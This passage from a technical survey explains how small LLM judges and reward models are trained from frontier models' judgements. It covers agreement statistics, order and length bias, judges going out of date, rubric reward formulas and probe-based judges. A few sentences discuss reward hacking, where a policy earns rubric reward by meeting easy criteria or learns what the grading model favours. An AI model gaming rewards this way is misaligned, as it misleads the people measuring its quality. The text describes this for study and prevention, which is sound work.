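Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept its overall pass rate but gave its verdicts at random. The reference judge passes 90% of answers and judge B passes 84%, so by chance they would both pass 0.90 × 0.84 of the answers and both fail 0.10 × 0.16. These add up to 0.772. The observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

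Shuffling the order of the answers in pairwise comparison usually brings chance agreement close to 50%, so raw agreement of 80% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. But kappa doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Judge B let through 2 of the 10 bad answers and rejected 8 good ones, and an evaluator screening for dangerous advice would want to see the two error counts separately.

For single ratings, researchers usually report a correlation, which doesn't detect a constant bias. A judge that scores every answer one point too high still correlates perfectly with the reference. This bias doesn't change how answers are ranked, but if every answer scored above 3 goes into a training set, it can let in answers that the reference would have excluded.

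A judge can also be much better at ranking models than at judging single answers. Cao and colleagues had ten models of similar ability answer 400 questions, then compared their own judges' verdicts on the answers with GPT-4o's. The 7-billion-parameter judge matched 68.7% of GPT-4o's individual verdicts, although some tests allowed five different verdicts, which makes exact matches harder. But its average scores for the ten models had a correlation of 0.948 with GPT-4o's, because many individual errors cancel out in an average. Such a judge could be good enough for a leaderboard but too unreliable to filter individual answers for training data.

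None of these measures shows whether the reference judge is right. Suppose the teacher agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the student agrees with the teacher on 90%. The student's agreement with people could then be anywhere from 70%, if every disagreement with the teacher is a new mistake, to 90%, if every disagreement corrects one. The developer can find the actual figure only by comparing the student's judgments with people's directly.

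### Early copies of GPT-4

Prometheus and JudgeLM, both from 2023, were among the first open judges trained on GPT-4's judgements. Prometheus learned to score answers against a rubric supplied with each question, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.897 with human scores. JudgeLM learned from 100,000 pairs of answers, each with GPT-4's scores and an explanation of them.

Hui Huang and others tested judges of this kind in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) and found that they were not a general substitute for GPT-4. The judges did well on tests that resembled their training data but fell behind GPT-4 on others.

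Later results show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter successor to Prometheus. It scored 95.2% on PreferenceBench, which its developers created, against GPT-4o's 78.6%. On a test built around known biases of judges, it scored 40.0% against GPT-4o's 76.3%. A larger judge can have the same problem. Cao and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter judge that beat GPT-4o on RewardBench by 90.0% to 86.7%, but scored 44.3% against GPT-4o's 66.4% on English-language conversations that people had judged.

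Wang and colleagues trained newer judges on far more varied data, and these judges hold up better across tests. Their results weaken the 2024 finding for models of GPT-4o's generation, but frontier models have improved a great deal since then.

### Order bias and length bias

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. Others favour the longer answer, even when the extra text adds nothing. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) measured both biases in nine open models. They took pairs of equally good answers and compared the models' verdicts before and after a change that should not matter.

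Swapping the two answers changed Qwen2.5-14B's verdict on 40% of pairs and OLMo-2-13B's on 94%, so OLMo-2-13B nearly always chose the same position. These rates exaggerate the problem for ordinary use, because the answers in each pair were equally good and the judge had only irrelevant features to go on. Padding one answer with filler changed 41% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's verdicts but only 3% of Qwen2.5-14B's. Larger Qwen models were less sensitive to both changes, though the largest still had a strong order bias.

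The way a paper handles the order of the two answers can change its results considerably. Singh and colleagues measure "consistent accuracy", which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. On this measure, a judge that guesses at random scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero, though its ordinary accuracy is 50%. Wang and colleagues ran most of their pairwise tests in both orders but reported the better of the two results. They did the same for GPT-4o, so the comparison with it is fair, but the accuracies in their table are higher than a user should expect.

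### How long a judge stays useful

Developers train a judge on answers from existing models, but it then has to judge answers from newer ones. Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their older, weaker models, which included Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, dated from June to October 2024. Their newer, stronger models, which included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, dated from September 2024 to March 2025. The older models solved 17% to 26% of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

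They trained three judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. Each judge learned from about 70,000 pairs of answers from one group of models, and they tested it on both groups. They repeated this with three training methods (fine-tuning, DPO and a combination of the two), which gave nine cases. The largest judge, trained with the combined method, had these consistent accuracies on questions it had not seen:

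| Judge's training | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| On older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| On newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

In all nine cases, a judge trained on older models' answers did worse on newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The newer answers are probably harder to judge, which would explain part of the drop, since the untrained models also did 3 to 5 points worse on them. A stronger model's wrong answers may contain subtler mistakes. But the judges were also out of date, because judges trained on the newer answers did better on them in every case. The gain was 4.0 to 7.6 points with DPO or the combined method, and only 0.3 to 2.0 with fine-tuning alone.

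Retraining did little harm to the judges' performance on older models' answers. The new judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. In most cases, an evaluator could therefore use the new judge for both older and newer models' answers.

Updating the old judge takes less compute than training a new one from scratch, but it worked less well. Singh and colleagues gave each DPO judge one more pass of training on the newer answers. On newer models' answers, the updated judges scored 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points higher than the old ones, and all three remained about 4 points behind judges trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues concluded that updating removed most of the advantage of retraining from scratch, but these scores do not support that. The judges trained from scratch had three passes through the newer answers, so longer updating might have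 narrowed the gap.

Accuracy fell more when the questions were new. Singh and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy on new answers to questions from its training data with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points, and the largest judge had the biggest drops. A plausible explanation is that a judge memorizes the correct answers to its training questions, and a larger model can memorize more of them.

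The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Judges trained on older models' answers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer models' answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. How quickly a judge goes out of date therefore depends on the subject. All of these questions have a single correct answer, and the two groups of models were less than a year apart, so the study does not show how quickly a judge of essays or advice goes out of date, or what happens over a longer gap.

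### Turning the teacher's criteria into programs

A developer can ask a teacher model to write its judging criteria as computer programs instead of training a student to copy its verdicts. Huang and colleagues describe a system called PAJAMA that works this way. They call the method program distillation, though the programs replace a trained student.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python programs for each of five sets of preference data. The prompt gave it one of ten criteria, such as relevance, clarity or logical structure, along with ten examples of better and worse answers. Each program reads a question and an answer and returns a score. A program for logical structure might check whether the answer keeps to one topic and take off points for contradictions.

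The system then turns the scores into a verdict:

1. It puts every program's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts one answer's score from the other's.
2. If the difference is too small, the program abstains. Otherwise it votes for the higher-scoring answer.
3. The system discards programs that do worse than chance on a small labelled set (usually 500 pairs) and keeps the best of the rest, between 8 and 21 per dataset.
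4. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is from its pattern of agreement with the others, and weights its vote accordingly.

The programs averaged 78.1% accuracy, close to OLMo-2-13B's 79.7%, and judged 439 pairs a second, compared with 9 for OLMo-2-13B. The strongest models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 87.7% and 87.8%. Two of the five datasets use GPT-4's labels as the correct answers, so some of these scores measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. On MultiPref, where the correct answer is the majority vote of four people, the programs scored 72.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 75.6%.

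The programs' quality depended heavily on the instructions. When the instructions left out the ten criteria, Claude wrote many near-duplicates, and accuracy on the JudgeLM data fell from 81.1% to 66.6%. The programs were fairly reusable across datasets. Applying one dataset's programs to another, after recalibration, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average.

A program scores each answer separately, so swapping the order of the answers cannot change its verdict. Other biases remained, and adding headings, bullet points and emojis to one answer changed 23% of the programs' verdicts, more than for any of the nine language models in the same test. Because people can read the code, they can try to correct it. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove bonuses for features such as lists, which cut the share of changed verdicts to 14%. But the decorated answer then won 53% of the time, up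 from 49%, so the edit made the verdicts more stable without removing the preference.

A deeper limitation is that short programs can measure only surface features of a text. Factual accuracy, for example, is scored by checking for names, dates, citations and suitable caution. A program can count the dates in an answer but cannot verify them. PAJAMA is therefore better suited to a quick first check than to judging difficult reasoning.

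### Training judges on written feedback

On subjective questions, the verdict often depends on which criterion the judge uses. A judge that scores stories for originality may pick a different one from a judge that scores them for accuracy, even if both apply their criteria carefully. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the right verdict does not indicate which criterion the judge should have used, because a verdict doesn't include the reasons for it.

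*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a judge on data in which each human preference comes with a one- or two-sentence reason. It uses on-policy self-distillation, in which the same model acts as student and teacher. The student compares two answers without the reason in its prompt, and the teacher, which is given the reason, scores the student's judgement token by token. The extra knowledge therefore comes from the human explanation rather than from a larger model.

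In one example, the human reason was that an explanation of a legal term was "difficult to read". When naming a criterion, the student split its probability among several, while the teacher put nearly all of its probability on "Readability". In another example, which involved judging a story, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83. The human reason focused on verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

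Hong and colleagues suspected that the first kind of signal teaches the student to memorise particular words, while the second helps it consider a range of suitable criteria. So they measured how much the reason narrowed the teacher's probabilities at each token, and left out the 70% of tokens with the most narrowing.

They compared the results with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, on a model with 30 billion parameters. The scores below are accuracies on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two tests that differ from the training data:

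| Training | Chat | Factuality | Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | Average of both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
| Feedback, all tokens | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Feedback, selected tokens | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

Without token selection, written feedback improved the judge's subjective judgements but not its overall performance, because it got worse in other areas, including mathematics. Selecting tokens raised the average by 2.3 points. Leaving out 70% of tokens at random gave an average of 79.6, so the benefit depended on which tokens remained. The best judge slightly beat Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, on RM-Bench, but its average across both tests was lower, at 82.5 against 84.5.

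The researchers also used the judges to pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a series of pairwise comparisons. Pieces picked by the new judge beat a reference answer 63.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those picked by the judge trained with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 decided which answer won, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the same pieces. The method also depends on informative explanations, because a comment such as "better overall" would give the teacher little useful information.

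### Using a small judge in practice

An evaluator needs a human-labelled test set that is kept out of training and is large enough to detect the errors that matter. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which could hide almost all the losses that Singh and colleagues found on newer models' answers. With 1,600 pairs, the margin falls to about 2 points. The set should include answers from every model family under comparison, since judges can favour models related to them.

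For pairwise comparisons, the evaluator should run the judge in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. If the verdicts differ, the evaluator can record a tie or ask a stronger judge. Randomising the order instead needs only one call per pair and stops one model from always benefiting from the better position, but each verdict can still depend on which order was drawn. The evaluator should also check whether the judge favours longer answers. Cao and colleagues, for example, included pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, because a judge that rewards length gets those wrong.

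Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge can recover some of the accuracy lost by using a small one. PAJAMA does this when its programs disagree or their combined confidence is close to 50%. With OLMo-2-7B as the second judge, sending it 32% of pairs gave 80.0% accuracy and was 2.9 times as fast as having it judge every pair, which gave 75.0%. The combination was more accurate because each judge handled pairs that the other was more likely to get wrong. With the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, sending 32% of pairs gave 83.8%, below the 87.7% it reached alone. So when the larger judge is much better, sending it only the uncertain pairs saves time but loses some accuracy.

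Routing works only if the small judge has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which may not hold for answers unlike its training data. A sensible precaution is to also send the larger judge a random sample of the cases where the small judge has high confidence. If the two judges start to disagree more often on these cases, the small judge may be out of date.

The evaluator should also repeat the human comparison for each new model or set of questions. If accuracy has fallen, the results of Singh and colleagues suggest training a fresh judge on the new models' answers rather than briefly updating the old one. If the set of questions is fixed, including them in the judge's training can raise its accuracy, but the evaluator then needs separate, unseen questions to measure how well the judge works on others. A judge used as a reward needs more frequent checks because the policy's answers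 change throughout training.

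## Reward models trained on a large model's judgements

A developer can collect a few thousand judgements from a frontier model in advance and train a small model to reproduce them, so that the frontier model doesn't have to score every answer during reinforcement learning. The small model can be a scalar reward model (the traditional kind, which outputs only a number), a generative reward model, or a rubric judge, which decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

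### Learning a score from preferences

To train a scalar reward model, the developer shows the teacher a question with two answers and records which one it picks as better. The student scores each answer separately, with the question included in its input, and training adjusts its weights so that the answer the teacher picked tends to get the higher score.

The standard loss for this training comes from a method for ranking by paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If d is the student's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, then:

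Probability that the preferred answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Bradley–Terry loss = −ln( probability that the preferred answer wins )

Suppose the student scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Then the difference d is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the correction is proportional to one minus the probability, so the wrong ranking produces a correction more than twice as large. Once the preferred answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is only 0.05 and further training on the pair changes the student very little.

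The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and training does not make scores for different questions comparable. GRPO is unaffected, because it compares answers to the same question. But a developer who builds a training set from every answer that scores above 1.2 could end up with good answers to some questions and poor answers to others.

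### Preference labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues used a model to produce harmlessness labels. They gave it a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked it a multiple-choice question about which reply fitted the principle better. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. For example, a label of 0.8 for reply A and 0.2 for reply B recorded a fairly strong but not certain preference for A.

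The preference model trained on these labels was a scalar reward model. Using a variety of principles for the labels rather than just one made the model noticeably more robust, probably because the quirks of any one wording mattered less.

The more general the principles are, the more of the value judgement people leave to the teacher. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), trained some preference models to discourage particular bad traits and another on a single broad principle about doing what is best for humanity. It warns that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. A teacher applying the broad principle has to use its own idea of what is best, and the reward model learns that idea from the teacher's labels.

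### What a preference label leaves out

A preference label records which answer was judged better, but not why or by how much. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*RM-Distiller*, 2026) tested what else a teacher could supply. They took 10,000 instructions with no existing labels, had four small models answer them, and asked a teacher to choose between two randomly selected answers to each. Using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) as the student, they compared ordinary training on the teacher's choices with a method that added three more kinds of information.

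One addition was the strength of each preference. The teacher rated both answers from 1 to 10, and the student learned to reproduce the gap between the ratings:

Margin loss = ( (r_preferred − r_rejected) − (s_preferred − s_rejected) )²

The margin loss for a pair of answers is ((r₁ − r₂) − (s₁ − s₂))², where r is the student's score and s is the teacher's rating. Suppose the student scores the better answer 0.8 higher. If the teacher rated the answers 8 and 3, the loss is (0.8 − 5)², or 17.6. If it rated them 7 and 6, the loss is 0.04. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.37 in both cases, and it keeps falling as the student moves the scores apart, even if the answers are almost equally good. The margin loss penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow.

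Zhou and colleagues also had the teacher create pairs of nearly identical answers. Answers from two models usually differ in length, layout and style as well as quality, so a student can learn to prefer a style. To prevent this, the teacher wrote its own answer, explained why the rejected answer was worse, and then changed the rejected answer as little as possible to bring it up to the same standard. For example, one user asks how to get the last element of a list L in Python. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which gives the first element. The edited answer recommends L[-1] and keeps every other word, so the index is the only difference the student can learn from.

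The teacher often failed to distinguish such similar answers when it rated them as a fresh pair, giving them the same or nearly the same score. The researchers therefore showed it the rejected answer's earlier rating and the record of the edit, and asked it to rate the edited answer on the same scale. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, this raised the student's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.8% to 78.7%.

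The last addition protects the student's knowledge of language, which can deteriorate when a model trains only to output scores. The student keeps its original output layer alongside the one that produces scores, and continues training to predict text, using the teacher's answers. If the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student also trains to match them through forward KL. The researchers could not get the necessary probabilities from GPT-4o, so they trained its student on the text alone.

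These are the student's RewardBench scores as they added each part:

| Training | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels, Bradley–Terry loss | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Margin loss instead | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Plus edited pairs | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| Plus language practice | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| The teacher's own score as a judge | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The full method closed about three-quarters of the gap between the basic student and GPT-4o. Some of the gain from edited pairs may come from having more data, because the researchers added those pairs to the original ones. The method helped most when data was scarce. With only 1,000 instructions and GPT-4o as the teacher, the full method scored 76.1%, while training on labels alone scored 50.3%, no better than guessing.

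Qwen3-14B did no worse as a teacher than GPT-4o, although it is presumably much smaller (OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size). This may be because it was the slightly better judge on this test, and because the researchers could train its student on its token probabilities as well as its text. When they trained the student on the text alone, it scored 78.9%, slightly below GPT-4o's student. A developer choosing a teacher should therefore consider how well it judges the task and what access it allows, as well as its size or reputation.

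The student still had a strong preference for style. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation. GPT-4o's student chose the better answer in 13.6% of these comparisons after training on labels alone and in 32.2% after the full method, so even then it chose the worse answer about two times in three. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o itself scored 48.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies. With GRPO and one set of prompts, the full method raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on a length-corrected chat test from 8.9 to 20.1, while the label-only reward model raised it to 17.9. GPT-4o was the teacher and also judged that test. In a separate trial on customer service for online shopping, five human experts rated answers from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.1 to 3.4 with the label-only reward model and to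 3.5 with the full method. The paper calls this a large margin, but distilling labels alone produced most of the improvement.

### Reward models that write a critique

A scalar reward model produces its score in a single pass, without working through the problem in writing. A generative reward model can check a calculation or compare an answer with the request before giving a verdict. It can also judge the same answer several times and combine the results.

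*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 2. For each question, the model writes principles for judging the answers, then uses them to critique and score each answer. Because generation is partly random, the principles and critiques can differ between attempts. The system runs several attempts in parallel and combines their scores by voting.

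For example, a reward model might score two answers 7 and 7 on its first attempt, which gives a policy nothing to learn from. If three more attempts score them 8 and 6, 6 and 7, and 8 and 6, the totals are 29 and 26. More attempts can make the reward finer as well as more reliable. DeepSeek also trained a second reward model to assess the critiques, which worked better than voting alone. With repeated sampling, the 27-billion-parameter model did better than models of up to 671 billion parameters, so a developer can choose between a larger reward model and more attempts by a smaller one. However, each attempt means generating another critique, and this extra computation is needed for every answer the policy writes.

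The usual way to train a generative reward model for several subjects is GRPO on a mixture of preference data. The reward model is itself the policy. It writes a critique and a verdict, and earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this method. First, a careful critique and a careless one earn the same reward if they reach the same verdict. Second, training that improves the model's judgement in one subject can worsen it in another, which is known as the see-saw effect.

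This interference follows from how training changes the weights. The gradient for a subject lists how quickly the model's error on that subject rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If g is a subject's gradient, λ is its share of the training and η is the size of the step, then the error on subject e changes by approximately:

−η × ( λₑ × |gₑ|² + Σ λ_d × (gₑ · g_d) )

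The sum runs over all the other subjects, and gₑ · g_d is the dot product of two gradients, which is negative when they point in conflicting directions. Suppose a model has two weights, with a mathematics gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−2, 1), and each subject gets half the training. The dot product is −2. For safety, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2, or 1.5, so the error falls. For mathematics, it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.5, so the error rises. The average error still falls, so training continues in the same direction while the model gets worse at judging mathematics.

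Su and colleagues saw something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model. After training on mathematics alone, it judged 96.4% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly. Adding programming data lowered this to 94.0%, and adding safety data as well lowered it to 92.6%. The safety data also raised the model's accuracy on safety from 68.0% to 82.2%.

Their remedy is the multi-teacher on-policy distillation that Xiaomi used for general abilities, with teachers that specialize in judging mathematics, programming and safety. The specialist for each subject scores the student's critiques token by token. If the student accepts a faulty step in a proof where the specialist would probably have objected, the tokens accepting that step can get a negative score even if the final verdict is correct.

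Su and colleagues made two adjustments to this method. Critiques of mathematics were long and contained 63% of all the tokens, against 15% for safety, so the researchers reweighted the subjects to count equally. Without this change, average accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on programming and 2.5 on safety. They also gave each specialist a list of criteria for its subject but did not show it to the student, so that the student would learn to apply the criteria without being given them. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, but it also lengthened the average critique from 3,488 tokens to 4,395, which makes the reward model slower to run.

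Their average accuracy over 16 sets of test questions was:

| Starting model | Before training | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.31% | 71.45% | 75.41% | 77.41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.08% | 72.72% | 76.06% | 75.11% |

The gains over mixed training are 3.3 to 4.0 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 4.60% to 5.55%. On average, the student surpassed its teachers with only one of the two starting models, though Su and colleagues emphasise that it can surpass them. Results were mixed on subjects outside the training data. For example, the student judged general chat better than the mixed-training model did, but it was worse on one test of creative writing.

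The specialists are the same size as the student, as in most such mergers, so these results do not show how well the method would transfer a frontier model's judgement to a smaller reward model.

### Calculating a reward from a rubric

When a judge decides on each criterion of a rubric separately, the software has to combine the decisions into one reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that also covers faults an answer should avoid. Desired qualities have positive weights and faults have negative ones:

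Reward = ( Σ w × g over desired qualities + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over faults ) / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds the quality or fault in the answer and 0 otherwise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a variant that subtracts the weight of any faults, divides by the total weight of the desired qualities, and sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

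Suppose a pupil asks why the Earth has seasons. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that the Earth's axis is tilted, 3 for saying that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons and 2 for mentioning the changing length of the day. Blaming the Earth's distance from the Sun has a weight of −4. An answer that explains the tilt and the length of the day, and avoids the fault, scores (5 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 0.79. The table compares it with some others:

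| Answer | Main formula | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the tilt and the length of the day | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Explains only the tilt | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Mentions opposite seasons and the length of the day, but not the tilt | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Blank | 0.29 | 0 |
| Only blames the distance from the Sun | 0 | 0 |

The choice of formula affects the advantages in GRPO only when a limit changes a score. Otherwise, each score is a rescaled version of the other, and GRPO rescales the scores in every group anyway. The variant's lower limit raises the last answer's score from −0.4 to zero, so the policy can't learn from these two scores that a blank answer is better than a false one.

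The second and third answers in the table show a more serious weakness. They earn the same reward, although only one contains the main explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. A developer can reduce it by grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

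A judge that gives a probability for each criterion, instead of a yes or no, can distort the weighted sum in another way. Suppose it gives 0.95 when one criterion is met and 0.05 when it is not, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another. All four scores are on the right side of 0.5, but meeting the first criterion raises its score by 0.9 and meeting the second raises its score by only 0.2, so the first affects the sum more even if their weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes limiting each criterion's scores using typical high and low values from the current group of answers.

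Frontier models often write the rubrics as well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several of them propose criteria independently, and a further step merges the proposals into one checklist. A program then checks any criterion with a definite answer, such as the correct option letter or time, and a language model judges the rest. A reward model trained on a large model's judgements can therefore depend on frontier models for both its criteria and the examples that show it how to apply them.

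### A small judge for rubrics

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with 1.7 billion parameters could judge answers against each criterion in a rubric. They took science questions, each with 6 to 11 criteria, from the rubric data of Gunjal and colleagues and had GPT-4o label whether each answer met each criterion.

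They tried three ways of getting a judgement from the small model, Qwen3-1.7B. It could write a verdict, or the software could compare the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The third way was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity:

1. Qwen3-1.7B reads the question, the answer and one criterion. Its weights stay frozen throughout.
2. The software takes the list of numbers that one of the model's later layers produces at the last token.
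3. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer meets the criterion.
4. Training adjusts only the probe's few thousand weights to predict GPT-4o's labels.

The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. On new science questions, the written verdicts scored 0.443, the comparison of "Yes" and "No" scored 0.449 and the probe scored 0.835. The small model's internal activity therefore contained much of the information needed to predict GPT-4o's judgement, although its written verdicts didn't reliably reflect it. Fine-tuning the model to write GPT-4o's verdicts raised the score of its written verdicts to 0.708, still well below the probe's.

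The probe needed little data, reaching 0.805 with labels for only 100 questions. It was less accurate on answers from two other model families, scoring 0.741. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical rubrics.

Xie and colleagues then used the probe as a reward. They fitted a new one with 500 answers, for which GPT-4o supplied 3,766 labels at a cost of about $2.43. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on the science questions and repeated the training with other judges, keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies against the rubrics:

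| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 0.232 |
| Probe on 0.6B model | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe on 4B model | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from 8B model | 0.609 | 0.594 |

(The agreement figures are for probes of the same design that the researchers trained on a larger set of labels.)

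Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced a better policy than training with the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge, and the probe took about a tenth of the judging time. But the larger judge had not been trained on GPT-4o's labels, which favours the probe, so the result is better evidence for training a judge than for choosing a small one.

The larger probes agreed more closely with GPT-4o but trained worse policies. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes scored many of the policy's answers near the end of the scale, which left GRPO little difference to learn from. A developer choosing a reward model should therefore measure its agreement with the teacher and also check how widely its scores spread over the policy's own answers, or compare short training runs. The experiment covers only one policy and one kind of question, so 1.7 billion parameters may not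 be the best size in general.

GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and also carried out the final evaluation. A policy that learned to produce the kind of answers GPT-4o rates highly would therefore score well on both the probe and the evaluation, whether or not its answers were better. The paper includes some independent checks. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's in 72 cases, while GPT-4o's scores favoured it in 80. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, training raised accuracy from 33.5% to 38.8%.

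These checks support the claim that the probe improved the policy, but they compare the trained policy with the untrained one, not with the policy that learned from the 8-billion-parameter judge. The main evidence for the lead of 0.643 over 0.594 is GPT-4o's own scoring.

The team also compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgement on 600 decisions from a second, more general set of rubrics. Agreement was 90.9% after weighting the criteria. Most disagreements concerned more subjective qualities, such as completeness and clarity, where a rubric's wording leaves more to the judge's discretion.

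### Comparing the three kinds of reward model

| | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work to score an answer | One reading | One or more written critiques | Usually one reading per criterion |
| What it can learn from the teacher | Preferences, or ratings of each answer | Verdicts, critiques or scores for each token | A decision on each criterion |
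| What a developer can inspect | The score | The critique and verdict | Which criteria the answer met |

A scalar reward model usually takes the least compute to run, because it generates no text. A rubric judge needs more readings, but each one takes little compute if the judge is a small probe. A generative reward model has to write text, and the critiques in RM-OPD averaged more than 4,000 tokens each. This kind of model makes most sense where checking an answer takes substantial reasoning, as with a long proof.

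The extra detail in rubrics and critiques mostly helps the developer and the reward model, not the policy. In ordinary GRPO, the policy receives only one number per answer, whether it comes from a rubric, a critique or a scalar reward model. A rubric can show a developer that a policy gained its reward by meeting the easy criteria. A critique can reveal a mistake in the judge's reasoning, although it may not accurately describe what determined the verdict. A developer can examine a scalar reward model only by testing it on more answers, for example with one feature changed. A probe-based rubric judge shows which criteria failed but gives no reasons.

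Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, compared several kinds of reward in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers. It solved 60.5% of them before training. Its score afterwards depended heavily on the reward:

- a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters: 11.3%
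- a generative reward model of the same size: 44.6%
- GPT-5 as the judge: 72.0%
- task-specific rewards, with an exact check of the answer for mathematics: 42.4%

The scalar model did by far the worst, although it was among the best on standard tests of reward models. But performance also fell when a program checked the mathematics exactly, so other parts of the training must have caused some of the decline. Feng and colleagues also used GPT-5 to grade the conversation task, which makes GPT-5's lead as a reward less convincing there. GSM8K avoids this problem because a program compares each answer with the known result.

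### From a team of judges to one score

A developer can also combine these approaches by using a slow, detailed judge to train a fast scalar one. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that does this for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The system's language models predict what a shopper might want and write a short explanation for each recommended product.

The detailed judge is a group of evaluators built on Qwen3-32B. When the judge grades an explanation, each evaluator checks one of seven qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy and attractiveness. A final reviewer combines their findings into a grade of superior, average or bad, and any serious defect makes the grade bad. The developers fine-tuned the judge on human labels and automatically constructed examples. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the texts it learned to grade.

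This judge was unsuitable as a direct reward, because running all the evaluators took too long and three grades were too coarse to rank a group of similar answers. The team therefore copied the judge's weights into a new model and replaced its text output with a single score between 0 and 1. They trained this reward model on lists of answers. For each superior or average answer, the loss is:

−ln( e^r / ( e^r + Σ e^r′ ) )

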